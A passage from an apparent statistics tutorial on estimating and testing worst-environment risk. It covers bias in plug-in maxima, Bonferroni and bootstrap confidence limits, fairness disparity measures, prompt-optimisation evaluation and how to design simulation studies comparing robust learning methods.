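If all twenty environments had 400 cases, the last figure would be 0.237, so about half of the bias in that row comes from the smaller samples. People therefore shouldn't compare plug-in maxima from benchmarks with different numbers of environments without a correction. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes the same point for accuracy, where the worst group is the lowest and the bias is downward. It combines $K$ image classes with $K$ visual styles, giving $K^2$ groups. If all groups have accuracies drawn from one distribution, the expected minimum falls as $K$ grows. The paper suggests averaging the few worst groups instead of using the minimum.

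One small environment can matter more than the total number. Van Hasselt gives an upper bound on the bias for independent estimates,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{K-1}{K}\textstyle\sum_e \mathrm{Var}(\hat R_e)},$$

and shows that the variance of the plug-in maximum is at most $\sum_e \mathrm{Var}(\hat R_e)$. For the five equal environments, the bound on the bias is 0.04, not far above the actual 0.023. Both bounds add up variances, so the noisiest estimate can dominate them. If one of the five had 25 cases instead of 400, its standard error would be 0.08. The expected maximum would rise from 0.223 to about 0.24, and the small environment would appear to be the worst about 40% of the time, although it is no worse than the others.

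*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports this problem for prediction sets that should contain the right answer 90% of the time in every group. Averaged over methods, the worst group's coverage was 85.6% to 88.4%, even with a separate threshold for each group. Part of that shortfall is an artefact of taking a minimum. When the paper simulates an exactly valid procedure, the lowest group coverage still falls below the target on average. Some minority groups in these simulations have only thirteen calibration points.

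### Confidence limits for the maximum

A confidence limit is more useful than a corrected point estimate in most reports, and the upper one is surprisingly easy. For each environment, compute an ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit $U_e$, so that $P(U_e\ge R_e)\ge0.95$. The largest of them is a valid 95% upper limit for the maximum risk. To prove it, take the truly worst environment $e^*$ again. Nobody knows which one it is, but it does not depend on the test sample. Since $\max_e U_e\ge U_{e^*}$,

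$$P\big(\max_e U_e\ge\max_e R_e\big)\ge P\big(U_{e^*}\ge R_{e^*}\big)\ge0.95 .$$

Lower confidence limits need a correction, because if one limit exceeds its environment's true error, the largest limit can exceed the true maximum. If five environments have the same true error and independent samples, the largest of their 95% lower limits is at or below that error only $0.95^5\approx77\%$ of the time.

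The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error among the $K$ environments. Each lower limit $L_e$ gets the stricter confidence level $1-0.05/K$, which is 99% for five environments. If the largest limit exceeds the maximum risk, then its environment $e$ has $L_e>\max_{e'}R_{e'}\ge R_e$, so that limit has failed by exceeding the risk it was meant to bound. Each limit fails with probability at most $0.05/K$, so the probability that any of them fails is at most 0.05, even if the failures are not independent.

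Suppose five environments have estimated errors of 0.24, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, each with standard error 0.02. The upper limit for the maximum is $0.24+1.645\times0.02=0.273$. The lower limit is $0.24-2.326\times0.02=0.193$, compared with 0.207 without the correction. If the environment with estimate 0.20 had only 25 cases and a standard error of 0.08, the upper limit would rise to $0.20+1.645\times0.08=0.332$, even though that environment has only the third-highest estimate. Computing an interval only for the environment with the highest estimate would still give an upper limit of 0.273.

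Bonferroni gives wider intervals than necessary when most environments are clearly far from the worst. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, narrow them with a method they call the zoom correction. For any proposed set of true values, they put a band around each value. The band's radius is either a common radius or half the value's distance from the largest proposed value, whichever is larger. Estimates for environments far below the top almost never leave their wide bands, so nearly all of the 5% error allowance remains for environments near the top. The confidence set consists of all proposed sets of values whose bands contain the observed estimates. The interval approaches the ordinary uncorrected one when one environment is far above the others. When all are equal, the common radius is the same as for intervals that cover every environment at once.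 The method also gives limits for the true maximum and can handle dependent estimates, such as those from two groups that share patients.

Software already exists for computing the intervals in each environment. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, a Python toolbox for medical imaging that computes an interval for every metric in every subgroup. It uses Wilson intervals for proportions such as accuracy, DeLong's method for the area under the ROC curve, and the bootstrap where no formula is available. It also tests for differences between groups and corrects for the number of tests. Sutariya and Petersen point out that two older toolboxes, AIF360 and fairlearn, lack such tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) similarly uses Wilson and bootstrap intervals for each subgroup, and compares each subgroup with all other patients using a Bonferroni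 correction.

None of these corrections is needed to get an upper limit for the largest error. The highest upper end among the ordinary two-sided 95% intervals is already an upper limit, at a confidence level of about 97.5%. For the lower limit, the analyst has to recompute the intervals at a stricter level. If small groups are dropped because of the minimum group size in *meval*, either limit covers only the groups that remain, and the dropped groups may be the ones with the highest errors.

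### Why the bootstrap fails near ties

The bootstrap draws new test sets from the observed one, with replacement, and recomputes the statistic on each. It works well for the risk in a single environment. For the maximum risk, resampling every environment, taking the maximum each time and reading off the percentiles is unreliable when the largest risks are nearly tied.

Suppose $K$ environments share the true risk $R$, each estimate has standard error $s$, and $m_K$ is the mean of the largest of $K$ standard normal variables. The expected plug-in maximum is $R+m_Ks$. A bootstrap estimate contains the noise of the original test sample plus the noise of resampling, which has about the same variance. Its standard deviation around $R$ is therefore about $\sqrt2\,s$, and the expected bootstrap maximum is $R+\sqrt2\,m_Ks$. The bootstrap estimates the bias by the difference between the two maxima,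 which on average is

$$(\sqrt2-1)\,m_Ks\approx0.41\,m_Ks .$$

The bootstrap estimate is therefore only 41% of the bias. In the five-way tie, the true value is 0.20, the plug-in maximum averages 0.223, and the bootstrap maxima average 0.233. More test data reduces $s$ but leaves the 41% unchanged.

When environments tie for the largest true error, the observed gaps between them are pure noise, but the bootstrap treats those gaps as real. Environments with lower observed error are therefore less likely to have the largest error in the resampled data than they would be in a new test set. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) gives the general rule that the bootstrap works for a function of some estimates if and only if the function is differentiable at the true values. The maximum is not differentiable when two environments tie for the largest error, so the bootstrap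 fails in that case.

Guo and He (2021), in *Inference on Selected Subgroups in Clinical Trials*, repair the bootstrap for the largest treatment effect among several patient subgroups, which is mathematically the same problem. In the notation for risks, with $n$ observations in total, they add

$$d_e=\big(1-n^{\,r-1/2}\big)\big(\max_{e'}\hat R_{e'}-\hat R_e\big),\qquad 0<r<\tfrac12,$$

to each environment's bootstrap estimate before taking the maximum. This closes most of the observed gap and leaves only the fraction $n^{r-1/2}$. If the true risks are equal, the observed gap is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so what remains is of order $n^{r-1}$, negligible next to the noise. If the true risks differ, what remains is of order $n^{r-1/2}$. That shrinks more slowly than the noise, so in large samples the lower environment drops out of contention, as it should. The average amount by which the modified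 bootstrap maximum exceeds the plug-in maximum estimates the bias. Subtracting the 95th percentile of that excess from the plug-in maximum gives a 95% lower limit.

Guo and He tested the method on 2,000 simulated trials, each with 200 patients per subgroup and no treatment effect in any subgroup. The ordinary method uses the usual 95% lower limit for whichever subgroup looks best.

| Subgroups | Coverage, ordinary method | $0.95^K$ | Coverage, corrected with $r=1/30$ | Coverage, corrected with $r$ chosen from the data |
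|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.0% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| 6 | 73.9% | 73.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 59.9% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| 12 | 54.3% | 54.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |

The ordinary method's coverage is almost exactly what the formula for independent lower limits predicts. The correction fixes the coverage but increases the bias when there is no tie. With two subgroups whose log hazard ratios differ by 0.5, the uncorrected estimate of the selected subgroup's effect has a bias of 0.022, while the corrected one with $r=1/30$ has a bias of 0.071 in the opposite direction. A small $r$ closes nearly the whole gap even when the gap is real. With 2,000 observations and $r=1/30$, it shrinks a gap of 0.06 to less than 0.002. The lower limit remains valid in such cases but is lower than it needs to be.

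Guo and He's real example is MONET1, a lung cancer trial that failed overall but seemed to show a benefit in East Asian patients, with a hazard ratio of 0.669. A later trial in that population did not confirm it. The original data were not public, so Guo and He built a synthetic dataset with a similar result. The ordinary 95% upper limit on the hazard ratio was 0.883, below 1. After correction, it was 0.894 if the subgroup had been the better of two candidates, but 1.012 if it had been the best of eight. Guo and He could not find out how many subgroups the trial's analysts had considered. Reports of a worst environment should therefore state how many environments the authors examined. *Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2021) extends the correction to non-randomised data with more variables than patients.

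### The same bias in measures of disparity

Fairness papers often report how much a model's performance varies between groups, and these measures have the same weakness. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the gap between the best and worst group, the largest deviation from the mean, and the variance across groups. They simulated 5,000 people in 5 to 150 equal groups. All six measures were too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups, even when the model was equally accurate for everyone. A company that compared disparities across 15 age groups and 40 languages could therefore conclude that the disparity was larger across languages when the true disparities were the same.

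Unlike the maximum, the variance has an exact correction. If $\hat a_k$ is the measured performance in group $k$, $a_k$ its true value and $\sigma_k^2$ its sampling variance, then for independent groups

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(\hat a_k)\big]=\mathrm{Var}_k(a_k)+\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2,$$

so one can subtract an estimate of the last term. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in each, that term is $0.8\times0.2/50=0.0032$. Uncorrected, this model would appear to have a standard deviation of nearly six points between groups, when the true figure is zero.

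Bootstrapping brings the bias back because each resample contains two layers of noise. In that example, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value in 1,000 simulations, even when Lum and colleagues applied the correction to every resample. Subtracting both layers raised coverage to 99.7%. When the groups did differ, coverage was 15.4% without a correction, 67.6% with one layer subtracted and 94.9% with both subtracted.

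The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult census data to predict who earns more than \$50,000, and compared true positive rates across age and racial groups. The smallest age group had 0.1% of the test cases. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero, which suggests a definite disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The classifier may still treat the groups unequally, but we can't tell from these data.

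### What ten groups do to a fixed test set

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied these problems in prompt optimisation, where a program rewrites a language model's instructions to try to improve its results. Papers in this area may report how much the best prompt found improves worst-group accuracy. That number depends on selecting both the best prompt and the worst group, and both selections rely on noisy estimates.

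Marchenko and Somov used three yes-or-no tasks: detecting toxic comments in CivilComments, from WILDS (eight identity groups, 3,584 test examples); deciding whether one sentence contradicts another in MultiNLI (ten genres, 4,991 examples); and detecting toxicity in six languages (2,907 examples). Every group had the same number of examples of each label, apart from a few dropped cases, so small groups could not explain the results. The main model was Gemma 3 12B. They compared a starting prompt with 36, 33 and 20 alternatives on the three tasks respectively, most of them from optimisers such as APE and GEPA. Eleven in each set were one-line edits that changed only how strict the prompt was.

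They scored each prompt by its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two labels) in the worst group. They compared prompts on the same 4,000 bootstrap resamples and corrected for the number of prompts. They also estimated how large a gain the best prompt would show by chance if none were truly better than the starting prompt.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
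|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-group gain, points | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain by chance, points | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Probability of such a gain by chance | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| How often the same group stays worst in resamples | 47% | 91% | 93% |
| Downward bias of the minimum, points | 1.31 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Only the MultiNLI gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. The last two rows fit the theory well. On CivilComments, several groups are nearly tied for worst, the worst one keeps changing, and the bias is more than ten times as large as on the other tasks. The true bias on CivilComments is probably even larger, because these figures come from ordinary bootstrap resamples, which underestimate the bias when groups are nearly tied. The confidence intervals for CivilComments are somewhat suspect for the same reason.

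To isolate the effect of the number of groups, Marchenko and Somov divided the MultiNLI examples at random into $k$ equal groups, leaving the examples and the model's answers unchanged. On the whole test set ($k=1$), 17 of the 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt. With ten random groups, the median number of significant improvements was zero. The average size of the differences did not change, but the intervals widened roughly as $\sqrt k$, as expected when each group has only $1/k$ of the data, so they were about three times as wide with ten groups. With the ten real genres, two gains remained significant. One genre, *verbatim*, was the worst for every prompt, and the largest gain there was 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the whole test set.

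A minimum can also hide an improvement. In the multilingual task, one prompt significantly raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, originally the worst language, by 6.1 points. But accuracy on German fell and became the new minimum, so the worst-group gain was only 2.4 points and not significant. Marchenko and Somov therefore recommend reporting both the gain in the originally worst group and the gain in the minimum. Using the same test data to choose that group and measure its gain inflates the apparent gain, but here by less than a twentieth.

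Even the significant gains did not carry over to other models. Four optimised prompts had improved the originally worst group on Gemma, but none of them did so on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. Three of the eight results on those two models were significant losses. A gain due only to sampling noise would shrink towards zero when retested, but it would not normally become a significant loss, so the prompts had probably adapted to Gemma's particular mistakes. A confidence interval for one model cannot show this, however large the test set.

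## Repeating the whole experiment to get a confidence interval

The intervals in the previous section apply to one trained model, so they leave out variation between training runs. Someone choosing a training method needs to know how large the largest error will be after training on new data, which depends partly on chance during training. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. On held-out recordings from the training source, the six word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On a different collection they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the run that did best on the held-out recordings did worst. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also varied only the seed and found that training variation was about twice as large as the sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark.

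In a simulation, the researcher can generate new data at will and so repeat everything. This is the procedure that Freni and colleagues use for their forests:

1. Draw new training data from every environment.
2. Train every method on these data.
3. Draw fresh test data from each environment, and compute each model's average loss there.
4. For each method, record the largest of these averages. Call it $M_b$ in repetition $b$.
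5. Do all of this $B$ times, and report the mean $\bar M$ of the recorded maxima with the interval

$$\bar M\pm t_{B-1}\,\frac{s_M}{\sqrt B},$$

where $s_M$ is the standard deviation of the $M_b$ and $t_{B-1}$ is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. It is 2.09 for 20 repetitions and 1.98 for 100, but 4.30 for three, a common number in work on neural networks. The test data come from the training environments because no mixture of those environments can have a higher risk than the worst of them.

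Taking the maximum causes no special problem in step 5, because each repetition yields one number and the interval is the standard one for a mean. Ties between environments therefore don't invalidate this interval, although they do invalidate the bootstrap.

The repetitions must be independent. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, recommend setting the random seed once, at the start, and giving each parallel part its own stream of random numbers. They show how one careless way of reseeding makes successive datasets share most of their random numbers, which can make the interval wrong.

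Methods sometimes fail to return a model. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, warn that dropping the failed repetitions for that method alone can make it look better than it is, since failures tend to happen on the hardest datasets. White, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *How to check a simulation study*, suggest programming a backup, as an analyst would use in practice. Freni and colleagues switch to a simpler but slower-converging algorithm when their standard solver doesn't finish. In a separate comparison, the main alternative gave almost the same maximum error as the standard solver (16.76 against 16.75).

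### Three maxima that are easy to confuse

Write $\hat f$ for the predictor that a method returns. It depends on the training data, so its risks change from one repetition to the next. Three quantities could then pass for "the method's maximum risk":

- $\max_e R_e(\hat f)$, the maximum risk of one trained model;
- $\mathbb E\big[\max_e R_e(\hat f)\big]$, the expected maximum over training runs;
- $\max_e \mathbb E\big[R_e(\hat f)\big]$, the maximum of the expected risks.

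Suppose a method has only two possible outcomes, equally likely, with these invented risks:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Outcome B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Every trained model has a maximum risk of 3, so the expected maximum is 3. But each hospital's expected risk is 2, so the maximum of the expected risks is 2. Averaging each environment's risk over the runs first hides the fact that every model does badly at one of the hospitals. As with the plug-in maximum, Jensen's inequality means that the expected maximum can never be smaller than the maximum of the expected risks. Here, though, the excess is real risk that comes from variation in training and affects one of the hospitals.

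The gap tends to be larger for robust methods. Take the earlier example of two hospitals where the outcome rises by 1 and by 3 per unit of input, and ignore the noise. The predictor with the lowest maximum risk has slope 2, but a finite training set gives $2+\delta$ for some error $\delta$. The risks are then $(1+\delta)^2$ and $(1-\delta)^2$, and the larger is $(1+|\delta|)^2$. If $\delta$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the expected maximum is

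$$1+2\,\mathbb E|\delta|+\mathbb E[\delta^2]\approx1+0.16+0.01=1.17,$$

while each hospital's expected risk is only 1.01. An error in either direction hurts one of the hospitals, and the maximum always picks that one. Now suppose the first hospital supplies three quarters of the patients and the analyst uses ERM, which aims for a slope of 1.5. With the same training error, the second hospital is practically always the worse off, and both quantities are 2.26. So averaging first would flatter the robust method by 0.16 and ERM not at all.

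The appropriate quantity depends on the use. A hospital network that has already trained its model needs that model's maximum risk, for which the intervals in the previous section are appropriate. A researcher comparing methods usually wants the expected maximum, which the procedure above is designed to estimate. The maximum of the expected risks would suit a system retrained every week, if a good week can make up for an earlier bad one at the same hospital. A reader also gets this quantity by taking the worst entry in a typical benchmark table, where each entry is an average over several runs.

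### What the interval covers

The recorded maxima come from finite test sets, so the procedure estimates $\mathbb E[\max_e\hat R_e(\hat f)]$, which is higher than the expected maximum risk because the plug-in maximum is biased upward. More repetitions narrow the interval around this higher value without reducing the bias.

We can calculate the size of this effect for the three-environment simulation with the bent lines. The predictor with the lowest possible maximum risk has a risk of 16.58 in both environment 1 and environment 2. In each of these environments, its error at input $x$ is $\pm1.75|x|$ plus noise, and the squared error of a single observation has a standard deviation of 15.2. Freni and colleagues generate their test sets in the same way as their training sets, with 1,000 observations split over three environments, so each risk estimate has a standard error of $15.2/\sqrt{333}\approx0.83$.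 The larger of two such estimates is too high by $0.564\times0.83\approx0.47$ on average. The next table repeats the calculation for larger test sets.

| Test observations per environment | Standard error of each risk | Expected recorded maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 0.83 | 17.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.34 | 16.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 16.67 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 16.61 |

With 333 observations, the ideal predictor would have a mean of 17.05 even after a million repetitions. Simulating test data takes very little computation compared with training, so there is rarely a good reason to keep the test sets small.

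The global version of the MaxRM forest has a reported maximum of 16.54, slightly below the theoretical optimum of 16.58. This is only an estimate, and its 95% interval, from 16.26 to 16.82, easily includes the optimum. Similarly, White and colleagues describe a method that is unbiased in theory but shows a bias of −0.094 after 100 repetitions. The standard error is 0.049, so the result doesn't conflict with the theory.

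The comparison with 17.05 is harder to explain. The ideal predictor should average that error on test sets of this size, yet the interval for the global forest ends well below it. The test data were probably favourable, since the ordinary forest's pooled and maximum errors are also below the values for the predictor it approximates. But the gap is more than three standard errors, which is a lot to attribute to chance. The post-hoc forest, at 16.75 ± 0.32, is just compatible with 17.05. A rerun with much larger test sets would show how close the forests are to the optimum. It wouldn't change the main result, since the ordinary forest is about eight points worse.

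The interval is for a mean, so it doesn't give the range of results to expect from one training run. It also applies only to one simulation design. Repeating the bent-line experiment produces new observations from the same three pairs of slopes, so a narrow interval is no evidence about other slopes, more environments or noisier outcomes. Morris and colleagues recommend varying such factors, preferably in all combinations, to reveal interactions between them.

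### How many repetitions

The ordinary forest's maximum error was 24.88 ± 0.46 over 20 repetitions. Turning the formula for the interval around gives the standard deviation between repetitions:

$$s_M=\frac{0.46\times\sqrt{20}}{2.09}\approx0.98 .$$

The half-width shrinks with the square root of $B$, so halving it to 0.23 would take four times as many repetitions, or 80, if the multiplier stayed fixed. The multiplier falls slightly as $B$ grows, so 72 or 73 would be enough. A half-width of 0.1 would take about 370.

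Quadrupling the test sets would narrow the interval about as much as quadrupling the repetitions, with no extra training, and would also halve the bias. For the predictor that the ordinary forest approximates, test sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.26 in environment 1, at least as much as the whole observed spread. Training seems to add little. In another experiment on the same problem, Freni and colleagues trained MaxRM forests 50 times and found that their predictions had a variance of only 0.018, compared with 0.604 for single trees. But a larger test set would hardly have helped in the speech experiments above, where the spread between training runs was 8.9 times as wide as the interval for test sampling.

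Morris and colleagues recommend choosing $B$ from the precision one needs. The standard error of a simulation result is called its *Monte Carlo standard error*, and for a mean it is $s_M/\sqrt B$. Setting this equal to a target $h$ gives

$$B=\frac{s_M^2}{h^2}.$$

In their example, they compare estimates of a treatment effect. They expect a standard deviation of at most 0.2 and want a standard error of 0.005, which requires $0.04/0.000025=1{,}600$ repetitions. The standard deviation is a guess, so a short pilot run helps. Their standard deviation turned out to be 0.209 in one of the two settings, which was close enough to keep the plan.

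Estimating a confidence interval's coverage by simulation, with a standard error of half a percentage point, takes 1,900 repetitions if the coverage is 95% and 10,000 if it might be as low as 50%. Guo and He used 2,000 simulated trials to check their lower limits for the best subgroup, which is about right for a coverage of 95%.

The target $h$ should depend on the smallest difference that matters. Siepe and colleagues recommend stating that difference before running the study, though they know of no general standard for choosing it. If a difference of 0.5 in maximum error would change someone's choice of forest, a standard error of 0.5 is too large and 0.1 is small enough. Morris and colleagues point out that a simulation can always continue from where it stopped, so the first guess at $B$ doesn't have to be final. The global forest takes 39 seconds to fit, so 60 extra repetitions would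 have added about 40 minutes of training.

Few simulation studies do any of this. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulations in a medical statistics journal, and 93 didn't mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Four of the 87 articles they could check gave a reason for the number of repetitions. In a later review of 100 psychology articles by Siepe and colleagues, 77 reported no uncertainty and eight justified the number of repetitions. Software is no longer an obstacle, since packages such as the one in *SimEngine* (2024) compute the standard errors automatically. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that leaving them out does most harm in computationally demanding studies with few repetitions, and studies of robust training for large networks fit that description. Freni and colleagues report well by these standards, with an interval on every simulated error in their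 main comparisons. But they don't say why they used 20 repetitions in one experiment and 100 in the others, and a standard error of 0.13 is too large to justify two decimal places in a figure like 16.54.

### Comparing methods on the same data

The post-hoc forest's maximum error is 16.75 ± 0.32 and the global forest's is 16.54 ± 0.28. The intervals overlap a lot, but that doesn't settle whether the two differ. If both forests train and test on the same simulated data, an unlucky test set raises both errors, and most of the bad luck cancels in the difference. The analyst should therefore compute

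$$D_b=M_b^{\text{post-hoc}}-M_b^{\text{global}}$$

in every repetition, and make an interval for the mean of the $D_b$. Its width depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two methods' results, since

$$\mathrm{Var}(D_b)=s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho\,s_1s_2 .$$

The observed difference is 0.21. With independent data for each method, the interval for this difference would have a half-width of $\sqrt{0.32^2+0.28^2}\approx0.43$, so the comparison would be inconclusive. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two methods' results, the half-width would be 0.14 and the global forest would be significantly better. The difference is significant if the correlation is above about 0.76, which two such similar forests could well exceed. Freni and colleagues publish only the separate intervals, so readers can't tell whether it is significant. The correlation doesn't matter when comparing the post-hoc forest with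 the ordinary one, because the gap of 8.13 is far larger than either half-width.

Morris and colleagues recommend matching the methods in this way even when they run in different software. One program should produce the data and export them to the others.

However, matching helps less with a maximum than with an average. Marchenko and Somov explain in their study of prompts that when the worst group changes from prompt to prompt, two prompts' minima come from different test cases, and their errors are no longer closely correlated. The improvement that the best prompt would show by chance was 2.9 to 3.5 times as large for the worst group as for the whole test set, partly for this reason and partly because each group is small.

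The bent-line simulation has the same problem. The predictor with the lowest average error almost always does worst in environment 1, while the one with the lowest maximum error does worst there about half the time and in environment 2 otherwise. If both are tested on the same data, test noise alone produces a correlation of 0.90 between their pooled errors but only 0.60 between their maximum errors. Pairing still halves the variance of the difference in maximum error, as much as doubling the number of repetitions would, and takes no extra work.

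### From two to eight environments

Three hand-picked pairs of slopes are limited evidence for recommending a method. For their main comparison, Freni and colleagues randomly generate between two and eight environments, each with 2,000 training and 2,000 test observations and five inputs between −1 and 1. In each environment, the true average outcome is a smooth random function of the inputs, drawn from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). The functions have mean zero and variance one at every point, and the noise has a standard deviation of $1/4$. They repeat each experiment 100 times.

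In the first version the inputs are uniform in every environment, so only the relation between inputs and outcome differs. The lowest possible average risk is then easy to work out. It comes from predicting the mean of the $K$ functions, which leaves an expected risk of

$$\frac1{16}+1-\frac1K .$$

This is 0.56 for two environments and 0.94 for eight. With two environments, that mean is halfway between the functions and has the same error in both environments, so it also has the lowest maximum risk. ERM and MaxRM therefore have the same ideal solution, and a robust method can only improve on ERM with three or more environments.

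In this design, the order of averaging also determines which method appears best. Each repetition draws new functions, so every environment has the same expected risk. Averaging each environment's risk over the repetitions and then taking the maximum would therefore give the average risk, apart from noise. The ordinary forest is built to minimise that average, so it would appear to be the best method, and the results would not show the advantage of robust training.

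With the maximum taken in every repetition, the post-hoc MaxRM forest and magging both had much lower errors than the ordinary forest, and the MaxRM forest was slightly ahead of magging. Freni and colleagues believe this is because magging has to split the data between its forests. For a fair comparison, they had changed magging to minimise the maximum mean squared error. Group DRO, implemented as a neural network, had the highest maximum error for every number of environments.

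In the second version, each environment also draws its inputs from its own Beta distribution, so they may cluster near one end of the range, in the middle or at both ends. The MaxRM forest now had the lowest maximum error for every number of environments, magging no longer consistently beat the ordinary forest, and group DRO was again last.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how badly magging can do in this situation. Each of its three environments has a single input, and the outcome follows a straight line with slope 3, −3 or 2. In the environments with slopes 3 and 2, 90% of the inputs are positive, while in the one with slope −3, 90% are negative. A good predictor can therefore follow the positive slopes for positive inputs and the negative slope for negative inputs. The best bent line has slopes 2.4 and −2.4 and a maximum risk of 18.28. Magging can only average the three lines,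 and its best average has slope zero and a maximum risk of 49.

The intervals in this second version account for less variation than those in the first. Freni and colleagues drew the parameters of the Beta distributions once for each environment and kept them for all repetitions. White and colleagues describe a similar case from their own work, where a simulation drew its random effects once at the start and so left their variation out of the results. Freni and colleagues' 100 repetitions vary the functions and the observations, but a different draw of the Beta parameters could give different errors, and the intervals don't allow for that. The theoretical argument supports the MaxRM forest's advantage over magging, but the size of that advantage in a new set of environments is uncertain.

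In the version with shifted inputs, Freni and colleagues also varied the settings of both kinds of forest. The MaxRM forest kept its advantage over the ordinary forest for every tree depth from 3 to 8 and for every number of inputs considered at each cut. The advantage faded only when leaves could be very small. This is expected, because a leaf with a single training observation already predicts that observation exactly, so the robust adjustment has nothing to change.

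### Identical environments, and what group DRO's result means

White and colleagues advise including a setting where the right answer is known. Freni and colleagues include one with five statistically identical environments, which all share one random function in each repetition. Every predictor then has the same risk in all five environments, so its maximum risk equals its average risk, and ERM and MaxRM have the same ideal solution. Robust training can't help here, but it could do harm if it prioritized whichever environment looked worst in the training data by chance.

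The MaxRM forest closely matched the ordinary forest at every sample size. Magging did worse, as expected, since each of its forests is trained on only a fifth of the data, and group DRO did worst. The five-way tie biases each method's recorded errors upwards by about 1.16 standard errors of a single environment's risk, so it hardly affects the comparison between the two forests.

| Simulation | Ordinary forest | MaxRM forest | Magging | Group DRO network |
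|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, different functions | Clearly above the MaxRM forest | Lowest | Close to the MaxRM forest | Highest |
| Different inputs and functions | Above the MaxRM forest | Lowest | Not consistently better than the ordinary forest | Highest |
| Identical environments | Level with the MaxRM forest | Level with the ordinary forest | Above both | Highest |

The control is also the best evidence for why group DRO did poorly. Group DRO has the same objective as the MaxRM forest and, when the environments are identical, as the ordinary forest too. It still came last in the control, so its objective can't be the reason there. The cause must be the network, how it was trained, or how much data it needs to learn this kind of function.

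Freni and colleagues used the network and code from Wang, Bühlmann and Guo, but trained on small random batches of data instead of full batches. They report no check of the network's settings like the one for the forests. In another of their examples, with one input and three environments, they measured the mean squared distance between each method's predictions and the ideal ones. Over 100 runs, it averaged 2.25 ± 0.19 for the MaxRM forest and 11.88 ± 1.07 for the group DRO network. Those half-widths imply standard deviations between runs of about 1 and 5.4, so the network was both less accurate and much less stable. Better tuning might reduce both its error and its variation between runs.

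Morris and colleagues warn that a poor implementation can make a good method look weak. Freni and colleagues accordingly claim only that their forest outperforms "an existing group DRO implementation". To test whether group DRO itself is at fault, one would have to train the same network by ERM on the same data and compare the two maximum errors. Without that baseline, the simulations show that this network is a poor choice for these smooth functions with five inputs, but not whether group DRO would improve a network that suited the problem.

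## Why the test should use the risk that training minimised

If a test uses a different quantity from the one training minimised, a poor score may mean either that the method failed at its task or that the analyst gave it the wrong task, and the score alone does not show which.

Write $A$ for the objective and $B$ for the criterion, both computed from true risks. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the predictors in the class $\mathcal F$ with the lowest $A$ and the lowest $B$. By definition, $A(f_A)\le A(g)$ for every $g$ in $\mathcal F$. This is the only guarantee that comes with minimising $A$. It holds for true risks and within the class, and it implies nothing about $B$. A trained predictor $\hat f$ approximates $f_A$, so its shortfall on the criterion has two parts:

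$$B(\hat f)-B(f_B)=\underbrace{B(\hat f)-B(f_A)}_{\text{imperfect training}}+\underbrace{B(f_A)-B(f_B)}_{\text{mismatch}} .$$

The mismatch is never negative, and neither more data nor a better optimiser reduces it. The other part can have either sign, because a badly trained model may happen to be closer to $f_B$ and so score better on the test than a well-trained one. If $A$ and $B$ are the same quantity, the mismatch is zero and the whole shortfall comes from imperfect training.

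### Forecasters and option prices

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a case with mismatch and nothing else. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset value one day ahead. The value is the square of a normal variable with mean zero and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ that changes daily. A statistician knows $\sigma_t^2$ exactly and forecasts the mean of the value, which is $\sigma_t^2$. An optimist always forecasts 5 and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. These are their average scores over 100,000 days, where the relative error is the absolute error divided by the forecast:

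| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the score in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The statistician loses to the pessimist on absolute error and to the optimist on relative error, although neither of them looks at any data. This happens because the statistician forecasts the mean, which is best only for squared error. The best forecast is the median, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$, for absolute error and $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$ for relative error. In the last row, the statistician uses the best forecast for each measure and wins every column with the same knowledge. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Under absolute error, a pessimistic forecaster beats a well-informed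 one when both report means, but the well-informed one wins when both report medians.

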